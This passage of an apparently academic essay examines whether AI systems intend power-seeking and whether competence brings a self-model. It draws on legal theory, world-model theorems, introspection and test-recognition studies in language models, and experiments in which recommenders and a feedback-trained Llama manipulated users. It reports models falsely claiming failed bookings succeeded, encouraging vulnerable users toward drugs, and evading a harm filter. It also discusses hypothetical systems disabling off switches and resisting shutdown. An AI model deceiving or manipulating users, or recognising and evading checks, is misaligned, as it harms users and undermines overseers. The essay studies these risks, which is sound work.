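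*The Phantom Agent*, by the legal scholars Gervais and Nay (2026), reports newer experiments on a related question. In fifty trials, an AI agent tried to build a small web server despite deliberate sabotage, such as missing software and corrupted settings. It sometimes gave up but never switched to a different objective. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, pairs of agents regularly bluffed, for example by inventing budget limits. These results call for caution because an AI coding tool designed the experiments, ran them and made the first evaluation of the results, with little human steering. The experiments also measured persistence, which is only half of what the definition requires. To complete the test, someone would have to give the agent a working server and see whether it stopped building one.

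### How much of the dispute is about a word

On the thin reading, any planner that gains power because power helps with its goal intends to gain it. It needs no malice and no consciousness. Ward and colleagues support this with a result about causal diagrams. An agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility, and earlier research on instrumental goals had arrived at exactly the same criterion. (The chain is necessary but not sufficient. It shows that an agent could intend the outcome for some choice of numbers, not that it does.)

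Part of the dispute is therefore about what "intend" means. One person may say that an AI would never intend to take power, meaning that it could not crave power, while another says that an AI would take power deliberately, meaning as a step in a plan. They could be predicting the same behaviour. The instrumental convergence thesis, whether or not it is true, is about what machines would intend in the second sense, and Searle's denial that machines can have real motives does not contradict it.

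But a system can intend to gain power without intending that anyone lose it. The trolley problem, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use to introduce their definitions, shows the difference. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The man's death is a side effect, because the person at the lever would still want to divert the trolley if the man were certain to die anyway. In another version, the side track loops back to the main line, and the five survive only because hitting the man stops the trolley. Here hitting him is a means of saving the five, because nobody would need to pull the lever if the trolley were certain to hit him and stop anyway. People usually judge pulling the lever less acceptable in the loop version.

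A machine could take away people's control as an intended outcome or as a side effect. One system might divert a city's electricity to its own computers, while another might disable the city's means of shutting it down. If a storm were going to cut off the residents' electricity anyway, the first system would still need the power, so their blackout is a side effect. The second system intends their loss of control, because that loss keeps it running.

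This difference helps predict what happens when people try to recover. The first system would have no reason to interfere if the city bought generators, unless it wanted their output too, whereas the second would have a reason to disable any new off switch the city built. Intended losses are therefore likely to be harder to reverse than side effects of the same size. This supports Carlsmith's emphasis on resistance, although side effects can also be permanent.

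Defining intent this way also leaves open whether a system needs a self-model. Under the belief-based version, a system can intend to avoid being switched off only if its model of the world includes its own off switch. A policy learned by trial and error might meet the behavioural version without such a model.

### Whether the conclusion survives a thicker notion of intent

Thick intent requires beliefs and desires like a person's, and accounts of it vary in strictness. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) discusses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account, on which someone acts with the intention of causing a result if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief.

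A planner with a goal and a model of the world comes fairly close to having intentions. The harder case is a "model-free" agent, which learns by trial and error and then looks up an action for each situation without predicting anything. Ashton and Franklin argue that even this agent can have intentions, because its reward functions as a desire and training has made it favour actions that led to the reward. They compare it to a person acting from habit, who can act intentionally without deliberating. On their view, an engagement-driven recommender might intend to change its users' preferences if it needs those changes to keep them engaged.

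They admit that "perhaps we are stretching belief too far", which is fair, because the agent cannot foresee what its action will do. They suggest that such agents count as intentional only when taken together with the environment that trained them. That makes sense, since the connection between action and result operated during training. But then the intention no longer belongs to the feed alone, and the feed by itself still has nothing much like a person's belief.

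The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a different thick account, in which an intention is a commitment. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains, someone who intends to do something filters later choices through that decision instead of reconsidering every option at every moment. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an agent with such a commitment has to work out how to carry it out, rules out conflicting intentions, and keeps track of whether it is succeeding. The account also distinguishes intended outcomes from side effects, because agents need not intend everything they expect to follow from their actions.

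Nothing on that list obviously requires consciousness. A coffee robot would qualify if it adopted "stay on until the coffee arrives" as a fixed part of its plan and rejected any option that might let someone switch it off. Another robot might have no lasting commitments and recalculate its best move every second, yet resist just as strongly because resisting came out best each time. On Bratman's account, only the first robot intends to stay on, although a person trying to switch either one off would notice no difference.

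Whether power-seeking planners intend to gain power depends on the account of intention. They all do on the thin reading, and some do on Bratman's account. None do if intention requires consciousness and they lack it. The choice of account does not affect how likely they are to take steps towards power.

### How the law manages without minds

Courts already deal with agents whose minds they cannot inspect, and with companies, which have no minds. They usually care less about whether a harm was intended than about who should be held responsible for it.

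Blame can be separated from intention in the formal theory too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame for an outcome by how much more likely an agent's action made it than some alternative would have, and they reduce the blame if the alternative was burdensome. Suppose addictive content gives a user a 30% chance of giving up reading and helpful content gives her a 10% chance. If the two are equally burdensome to provide, the degree of blame for choosing the addictive content is 0.2, whether or not anyone intended her to stop reading. Blame can also be calculated from the probabilities that an agent should have had. A doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug because he never read the warning is still to blame, even if he sincerely believed the drug was safe.

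Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) apply similar reasoning to AI in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They worry that if liability depends on intent, people could escape it by using a program that has none. They would hold the people and companies behind AI systems to objective standards, such as reasonable care, regardless of intent, so that no one could lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with a machine.

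Courts do sometimes consider what a person really meant, and Ayres and Balkin explain why. An American public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Without that protection, people might be afraid to say things that are true and useful. A language model has no such fear and no liberty to protect. If it invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers took reasonable care, as with a defective product. By the same reasoning, the company that runs the feed could be liable for a foreseeable loss even if that loss was only a side effect.

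The title of Ayres and Balkin's paper calls AI programs "risky agents without intentions", but they would also let courts ascribe intentions to these programs where a legal rule needs one. Courts would presume that the programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Ayres and Balkin draw on a rule in tort law that treats people who know a result is substantially certain as if they had wanted it. The presumption resembles indirect intent, but it doesn't require the program to foresee anything.

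Gervais and Nay go further in treating machine conduct as intentional, but they too keep responsibility with people. They argue that intent in law has always been a tool for allocating responsibility. In an American contract case, a man claimed he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm, and the court looked at what his words and conduct would reasonably have conveyed. Courts also convict companies of crimes by attributing employees' knowledge to the company. Similarly, a court could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose without making the system a legal person or giving it rights.

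Under one proposal, courts would consider five factors: how much initiative the system takes, whether it persists with a goal despite obstacles, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. Only the first two have much to do with whether the system was pursuing the outcome. Opacity, for instance, makes intent harder to prove but isn't evidence of it. It may still be sensible to hold a company liable for a system that nobody can explain, but a ruling on these grounds would be weak evidence of what the system was pursuing, and neither side in the dispute about optimisers should rely on it for that.

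In criminal law Gervais and Nay are more cautious. They reject the idea that a machine can be guilty, since nobody can meaningfully punish one, and would ask whether the people who deployed it consciously ignored a serious risk. They also suggest endangerment offences, which would punish the release of an inadequately controlled system before it had hurt anyone. Such offences suit lasting harm better than damages do, because damages cannot give a user back the years she lost to an app, and people who had permanently lost their influence over society might have no court to go to.

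## Whether competence brings a self-model with it

A court can assign responsibility for a harm without settling what a machine represents. It is harder to predict whether the machine will resist correction, because a planner can only work around an off switch that nobody has ever used if its model of the world includes the switch. If every system capable of lasting harm had to contain such a self-model, people who think optimisation alone is enough and people who think lasting harm takes a self-aware planner would be describing the same systems, and much of their disagreement would disappear.

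Several theorems show that a system that does well enough at certain tasks must contain a model of its surroundings. Whether it must also model itself depends on the theorems' assumptions.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe a regulator whose action $R$ combines with the state $S$ of some other system to produce an outcome $Z$. On their definition, regulation succeeds when the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure the variation by entropy,

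$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k),$$

which is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Their theorem is that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy always takes the same action in the same state of the system, so that $R = h(S)$ for some function $h$.

To prove this, suppose the best regulator sometimes takes one of two actions and sometimes the other in the same state. If the actions lead to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy by favouring the outcome that is already more common overall, so it was not the best. If they lead to the same outcome, a simpler regulator can always take just one of the actions.

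Conant and Ashby call a regulator of this kind a model of the system. They conclude that a brain must form models of its environment insofar as it is successful and efficient at keeping its owner alive. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a rule that assigns actions to states. A thermostat has such a rule but predicts nothing. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the rule could assign the same action to every state. By this standard, a roof would count as a model of the weather, because it keeps a room dry by doing the same thing in all weathers.

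Under the theorem, a regulator also counts as good if it keeps the outcome constant, even when that outcome is bad. A thermostat that always let the pipes freeze would have an outcome entropy of zero. Conant and Ashby themselves note that needlessly complicated regulators can do just as well without being models. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the mathematical result neat, but according to *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, the mathematician John Baez doubts that Conant and Ashby's paper proves what it set out to prove. In *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) accept that many artificial systems perform tasks with no apparent model. They rework the theorem so that an observer ascribes the model to the agent, and the model may be trivial.

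### Agents that cope with changes around them

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that the phrase "world model" is still ambiguous. People apply it to learned simulators and video generators, among other things. Newer theorems avoid this ambiguity by stating exactly what information an agent must have.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. The changes are interventions on the environment's variables, such as making a disease more common. The agent has information about what has changed but cannot retrain. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best policy.

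If the regret is zero for every such change, and for every random mixture of changes, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal structure of the environment. The reconstruction covers everything that affects the agent's utility, including variables the agent never observes, and it works in all but a few finely tuned environments. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

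A simple case gives the idea. An agent labels simulated patients ill or healthy and scores 1 for each correct label. In fact 20% are ill, but an outside observer does not know this. The observer tells the agent that a random share $q$ of the patients are now certain to be ill, while the rest are as before. The agent should start to label everyone ill when

$$q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.5,$$

which happens at $q = 0.375$. An observer who sees the switch at that point can work back to the original 20%. The proof uses mixtures of this kind to find the probabilities of all the relevant variables and which of them affect which.

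The theorem covers only decisions that do not influence the environment, so it applies to diagnosing a patient but not to treating one. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to lift this restriction, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that claims to have done so. Another restriction matters more for self-models, which is that the agent need not cope with changes to its own decision, such as people switching it off or overriding its choice. An agent could therefore meet every condition of the theorem and contain no information about what happens when people intervene in these ways.

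### Agents that reach many different goals

Richens and colleagues consider agents whose actions do change the world. Their world has a finite number of states, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent is given goals. A goal can be a sequence of tasks, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger, or a choice between sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal with up to $n$ steps, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

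Let $P$ be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem says that anyone who can query the agent's choices can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.3 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.23 of the truth for an agent that can manage 10 steps, 0.07 for 100 steps and 0.02 for 1,000.

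The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. An observer who does not know this figure has the robot push the door ten times and bet on whether it will open at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The robot's first action commits it to one bet, and it reaches its goal if that bet is right. When $r$ is 2, "more than 2" is the better bet, with a 62% chance of success. When $r$ is 3, "at most 3" is better, with a 65% chance. A good agent therefore switches to "at most" when $r$ reaches 3, and the observer concludes that the door opens about three times in ten. If the door opened on 60% of pushes, the agent would switch at 6.

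Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

By contrast, a short-sighted agent only needs to know which next action works best. If a robot only ever has to open a door with its next action, it needs to have learned that pushing works better than pulling, but it doesn't need to know whether pushing works 30% of the time or 90%. The paper proves that nobody can recover useful estimates from an agent that is good only at goals of this kind. A feed that aims only at the next click is short-sighted in this sense, so its success does not show that it contains a model of its users, though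 it can still gain from later effects that it cannot represent.

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents to act at random and to see only part of their situation. Oddly, the result still holds when every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. An agent can wander at random and reach its goal without detecting it, yet still need to know the right odds to choose the better bet at the start. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might fail if speed counted, and that it does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes.

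*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent does well on average, and shows that agents with a partial view also need memory. If two histories end in the same observation but require opposite bets, an agent that treats them alike must lose on at least one.

In all these results, the model is information that one can extract from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses the model to plan, or established what the agent can be said to know.

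### A chess program and an unplugged robot

A chess program can plan well with a model that contains only board positions. If someone turns the computer off mid-game, the program loses on time, but no position in its model represents the shutdown. Better chess training would not teach it to represent the shutdown, because no move on the board turns the computer off.

By contrast, a cleaning robot that runs on a power cord fails at its task if the cord comes out. Suppose this often happens when it drives through a certain doorway, and someone later plugs it back in. If the robot's goals depend on whether it has power, "unplugged" is a state like any other, and the theorem about varied goals applies to that state too. A robot that reaches enough of those goals must contain an estimate of how often driving through the doorway unplugs it.

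This is the beginning of a self-model, but it may be only that. The robot could represent the doorway as a place where everything stops, without representing why. Suppose its owners gave it a battery. A robot that represented itself as a machine that needs power could work out that the doorway was now safe, while one that represented only the stopping place would keep avoiding it. The battery changes the agent rather than its surroundings, and neither of the theorems by Richens and his co-authors requires an agent to cope with such a change.

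The theorem about varied goals does not cover permanent shutdown. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can leave every state through some sequence of actions. Turner and colleagues used a world where the agent can never leave the shutdown state to argue that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Combining the two theorems therefore does not by itself show that a competent agent must both foresee its permanent shutdown and avoid it.

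The theorem also guarantees little about rare events. If an action leads to shutdown once in a thousand times, and the agent can manage 100 steps with $\delta$ at 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.005, almost five times the true probability. The agent could therefore satisfy the theorem while treating shutdown as impossible. This means a competent agent can ignore the off switch if people hardly ever use it during training.

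Nayebi points out that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. But another of his results gives some support to the idea that competence brings a self-model. If a hidden condition changes which bet is right, an agent that does well on average must keep track of that condition. The argument seems to apply to facts about the agent too. If a robot's jobs go differently when its battery is failing, or when its owners are about to replace it, the robot must track those facts about itself to do the jobs well.

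### Agents that are part of the world they model

In these theorems the agent is outside its environment. It receives states and sends back actions, and nothing in the environment can alter how it works. Real machines, however, are physical objects that people can open, copy and retrain. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, two researchers in agent foundations, call such agents "embedded" because they are part of the world they have to model. A complete model of that world would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. An embedded agent has to use a less complete model, which may leave out the agent.

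*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) asserts that a sufficiently general model of a system's surroundings must also represent the system. This is nearly true by definition, because leaving the system out makes the model less general. The claim doesn't show that a system needs such a general model to be good at any particular task.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows how an agent could include itself in its model of the world. Its agents hold beliefs about which universe they are in, and each possible universe contains both an agent and its environment. Their predictions converge on the truth if, roughly speaking, their initial beliefs do not rule it out. Such an agent can also treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. The mathematics shows that such a self-model is coherent, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

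### What language models detect in themselves

Language models give more direct evidence, because researchers can question them and examine their internal activity as they answer. The answers alone are weak evidence, since a model that has learned from human writing can describe an inner life it does not have. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tries to address this with a method called concept injection. Lindsey finds a pattern of activity that corresponds to a known concept, adds it while the model is processing other text, and asks the model whether it notices anything. Because the text never mentions the concept, a correct answer has to come from the model's internal state.

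Lindsey works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and first published the experiments in October 2025. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injected concept in about 20% of trials, and that weaker models did much worse. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed* adds that this was the rate under the best conditions, and that the models often gave details about their experience that nobody could verify. In other experiments, the models had some ability to tell their earlier internal states from text they had read, and could adjust their internal activity when told to "think about" a concept. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls these introspective abilities highly unreliable and dependent on context.

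Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). The lack of false alarms matters because a 20% detection rate would mean nothing if the models also reported injections in 20% of trials without one. The ability was strongest when the model answered as the assistant shaped by its later training, so they infer that it comes mostly from this stage and not from the earlier training on large amounts of text.

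Researchers disagree about what the model detects. An injected pattern for "bread" could make a model talk about bread without any introspection. The pattern alone less easily explains why the model would say that someone had tampered with its thoughts, since bread has no particular connection with tampering. This is the best reason to take the experiments seriously. But Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models and found that the models often detected that something was wrong but could not identify the injected concept. The models then guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". Detection also took fewer words than correct identification. A model like this can detect a disturbance but has little access to the content of its own thoughts.

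The results also depend heavily on how researchers ask. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an open model. By default, the model denied that a concept had been injected, although its internal activity contained clear signs of the injection, which faded in the last stages of processing. When the researchers added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The document also improved the model's guesses about which of nine concepts had been injected, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits of information. Perfect identification would carry about 3.2 bits if the concepts were equally common. The experiment shows that a model's denial is weak evidence that it has no information about itself.

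### Whether language models recognise tests

A model can detect an injected concept without representing itself as something that people can retrain or switch off. Recognising that it is being tested comes closer, because that is a fact about the model's own situation. This ability also matters for Carlsmith's argument about resistance, because checks work badly on a planner that can recognise them.

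*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reviews the early findings. Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned about being tested during an information-retrieval task. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify tests of its alignment from transcripts, and often their precise purpose. Other models could describe tendencies they had picked up in training, such as making risky decisions or writing insecure code, although nobody had trained them to do so.

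Later studies looked for the same information inside the models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to distinguish test prompts from ordinary prompts using the internal activity of six models. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that test recognition increases with model size along a regular curve, though its largest Llama model had 70 billion parameters and the curve might not hold for much larger models.

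A probe might separate test questions from everyday requests by style alone, since test questions are often tidier and more self-contained. The model would then represent a difference between two kinds of text without representing that one kind means people are examining it. Cases in which a model itself raises the possibility that it is being tested are more convincing, but there are fewer of them, and some Claude models have misjudged their own situation. Recognising a test also does not show that a model uses that information in its plans, which Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness requires.

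### How far up the five levels the theorems reach

The five levels of inner equipment run from no model to reflection on one's own goals. The good regulator theorem requires no more than a thermostat has. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires a model of the surroundings, including their causal structure, but its original version leaves out the effects of the agent's own actions. The theorem about varied goals does require a model in which those actions are causes, because it recovers what each action leads to. It does not cover systems that only have to get the next step right.

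A capable system may or may not represent itself as something that people can stop, depending on its work. If a system spends weeks on an office project, people will interrupt it, restrict its access or replace it with a newer version. If these events are common and affect the results, training for such work should favour systems that can predict them. A system that could take control through its own broad competence is therefore likely to have a self-model. Current language models already have parts of one, partly because their training data includes so much text about language models.

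The pressure to develop a self-model is much weaker for a content feed or a lender's scoring program, because the system's own condition seldom changes which answer scores best. So becoming competent enough to seize power probably brings a self-model with it, but being given power by people probably does not.

The theorems give no support to the claim that competence brings reflection. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the agent is given its goals and must be good at all of them up to a certain length. An agent that reflected on a goal and refused to pursue it could have no chance of achieving it, and would therefore count as less competent. The ability of some language models to describe their own tendencies is more relevant evidence, because a system cannot deliberately revise a tendency it has no information about. However, being able to describe a tendency does not imply wanting to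 change it.

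## Experiments in which learning systems changed people they were not told to change

Even without a self-model, a content feed could learn to change its users if doing so raises its score. Researchers have looked for this in simulations, where the "users" are a few numbers in a table, a path-finding program or a language model playing a part. Such experiments can show what a training process favours, but they are poor evidence of how easily real people change.

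### Changing the users instead of the predictions

Russell worried that a feed can raise its score by making people easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, studies when training leads a system to do this. Auto-induced distributional shift is their name for a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs. A feed can change who uses it, for example by driving moderate readers away with inflammatory articles, or change what a given reader likes. Such shifts are not always bad. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to reduce the number of collisions it will later have to warn about.

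Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people often confuse when they say a system "has an incentive". An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner actually adopts the behaviour. Suppose a system predicts readers' clicks, and its accuracy would rise if the hard-to-predict readers left. An incentive to drive them away is then present. But if training only compares each prediction with the next click, the learner gets no information about who came back the following week, and the incentive stays hidden. Engineers may be relying on this without realising it, and a change in the training method could reveal the incentive.

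### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two tests, so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

In the prediction test, a learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero. It has no clues to their values, so its best guess for both is 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, guessing 0 for both gives a total squared error of 2 per round on average. Always guessing just over 0.5 for one number and 0 for the other reduces the average total to about 1.25. The first guess adds about 0.25 to the error on its own number, but it removes the error on the other by making that number predictable.

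The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The training is supposed to count only the present reward, so the learner should defect. A learner that cooperates fails the test, because it has given up reward now for a better position later.

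Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the speed of learning. Nothing else changed, and each learner still trained only on its present score. With large populations, the learners often failed, and more frequent copying made failure more likely.

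The outer loop has this effect because a learner's latest score depends partly on what it did earlier. Suppose five learners all cooperate and score 0. If one switches to defecting, it scores 0.5, so the loop copies it over another learner. In the next round the copy scores 0.5, but the original scores −0.5 because it defected the round before. A round later both score −0.5 while the cooperators still score 0, and the loop starts to copy cooperators over the defectors. Defection never spreads far, although it is the better move in every round.

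Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs even without an outer loop. It usually repeats its last action, so most of its experience of cooperating came from rounds that followed cooperation, which made cooperating look better than it was. Krueger and colleagues had to give it a particular starting memory to get this result; without that, it always learned to defect. So short-sighted training usually hides the incentive but isn't guaranteed to.

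They also tried a remedy they call context swapping. It rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's sacrifice goes to whichever learner arrives next. Failures in both tests fell almost to the level of the ordinary learners, though with ten learners and copying after every round, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

### The simulated news feed

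The same researchers then simulated a news feed with ten types of reader and ten types of article. When a reader arrives, the feed predicts what they will click and puts one article at the top. Seeing that article always raises the reader type's interest in its topic. Reader types also become more loyal in proportion to how much they like the top article, and so return more often. The simulation was built so that readers change whatever the feed does, and the experiment tested whether an outer loop would make them change more.

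In each of 20 trials, Krueger and colleagues ran 20 learners with and without the copying step, which selected learners only for accuracy. With copying, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers changed faster, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the readership had typically shrunk to a single type.

A more accurate feed might change readers more just because it is better at showing them what they like, so it helps to compare equally accurate feeds. Below 60% accuracy, the feeds with copying caused less drift than the others. They caused more drift only above 60%, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could benefit from changing their readers. Context swapping, which moved learners between copies of the simulated world, did not help. Readers in different copies had developed different tastes, so the swapping mostly interfered with learning.

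Each learner in this experiment was a small network that predicted clicks from a reader's type. It had no information about what an article would do to a reader later, and no self-model. The study measured readers' interests and loyalty but not their agency. The researchers ran the simulation until the readership settled, to check that the extra drift was not temporary. But the drift could hardly have reversed on its own, because in this simulation interests change only when the feed shows something.

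### Whether the learner or the selection has the intent

Ward and colleagues test for intent by considering what would change if the outcome were certain anyway. In the prediction test, suppose the first number were always 0, whatever the learner guessed. The individual learner would train as before, since it only reduces its present error. But the outer loop would stop copying learners that guessed above 0.5, because such a guess would now only add error. So in the thin sense the intent belongs to the selection, or to the learners and the selection together, and not to any single learner. Ashton and Franklin reached a similar position about agents that act from habit.

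If engineers then froze the winning learner and installed it, it would keep making the high guess even though nothing in the system was left to adjust it. An inspector who examined only the installed program would find a short-sighted predictor with an odd bias.

This matters for real feeds because an outer loop need not be software. A company that runs several versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one with the best figures is doing much the same thing by hand, and nobody there has to know why that version did best. Knowing that a feed's code optimises only for the next click is therefore not very reassuring if the people choosing between versions look at the whole month's figures.

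### Recommenders that aim for the long term

By 2022, companies were increasingly training recommenders to raise engagement over the long run, which makes the incentive to change users' tastes plain. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, which Micah Carroll wrote with Russell and two others, simulated what this could do. Each simulated user's taste is a direction on a circle, and users find items that point the same way as their taste more engaging. All the users start near 130 degrees, but users with tastes around two other directions choose more predictably, so a recommender can engage them more. Users also drift towards tastes that suit what they expect to see.

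A short-sighted recommender pushed users towards one of these spots, and a long-term recommender pushed them there much harder. Carroll and colleagues scored users' choices against three sets of tastes: those they had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They called the changes in taste under random recommendations "natural" shifts.

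| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender was the most engaging, but the items it used to engage users were worth nothing to them by their original tastes. The last column shows a recommender that was also rewarded in training on the other two measures. It kept users' tastes much closer to what they would otherwise have been. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is almost 30%, which a company might consider significant.

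The result fits Carlsmith's expectation that people can correct passive harm by changing the objective. It also depends on a simulation that Carroll and colleagues designed to reward shifting users' tastes, and they say that not every real setting will be like this. The recommenders had no self-model. The researchers showed that a recommender could be trained on their predictive model of users instead of on real users, so it could benefit from a world model without containing one. They did not measure agency or test whether users' tastes returned to what they had been once the recommender stopped.

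Comparing users with a "natural" baseline would also penalise good influence, such as that of a good teacher. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies this problem formally, in a setting where the same event can be good by a person's earlier preferences and bad by her later ones. It shows that existing methods of aligning AI with people's wishes may reward a system for influencing those wishes. It also compares eight plausible definitions of alignment and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. So designers can penalise a shift in preferences once they have decided that it is bad, but nobody has a general rule for deciding.

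### Language models trained on users' ratings

A language model has far more information about people than a click predictor does. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. They let it talk to users played by other language models, collected a thumbs up or thumbs down for each conversation, trained it on the ratings and repeated the process.

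In one setting, a user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating to a model that admits it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York. In a setting modelled on therapy, users tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, rewarded the model for encouraging them, and it learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

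Most real people probably wouldn't reward that kind of encouragement, so Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who did. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice. It could identify them from background information about each user, such as a hint that someone was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The effect remained when the background did not describe these users as gullible. Training favours this behaviour because the model gets good ratings from both groups only if it treats them differently.

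Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another language model remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at catching. This is the mechanism Karnofsky described, in which correction leaves behind the harms that correctors miss. The model did not need to represent the filter for this to happen, because it never trained on the false claims that the filter removed.

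Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, though it did improve the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored the same as the original on those tests. Routine measurement can therefore miss passive harm. Another language model could still recognise the more blatant cases when given conversations like those in training, which the standard tests did not examine.

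Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often proposed to manipulate or deceive them for their own benefit. If the written reasoning accurately reflected how the model reached its answer, it would be evidence of intent by Ward and colleagues' standard. Earlier research has found that such reasoning can be inaccurate, so Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

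Planning far ahead played little part in these results. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and when the researchers tried up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase much, which they attributed to unstable training. Llama presumably has a fair amount of information about people and some about itself, but the experiment did not establish whether it used either. The nearest thing to a measure of agency was the share of hesitant users who did something harmful after the model's advice. That share rose sharply, but the researchers call the setting unrealistic because users who took the harmful step always had a good experience. The researchers did not follow users beyond the conversation, so the study provides no evidence about lasting loss of agency.

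Later experiments suggest that the effect is fairly general and often small. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. They report more deceptive or otherwise harmful content in nine of ten comparisons. One kind of disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. In the one exception, the other model's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Human raters preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 56% of cases. El and Zou measured changes in the messages but not in the audience.

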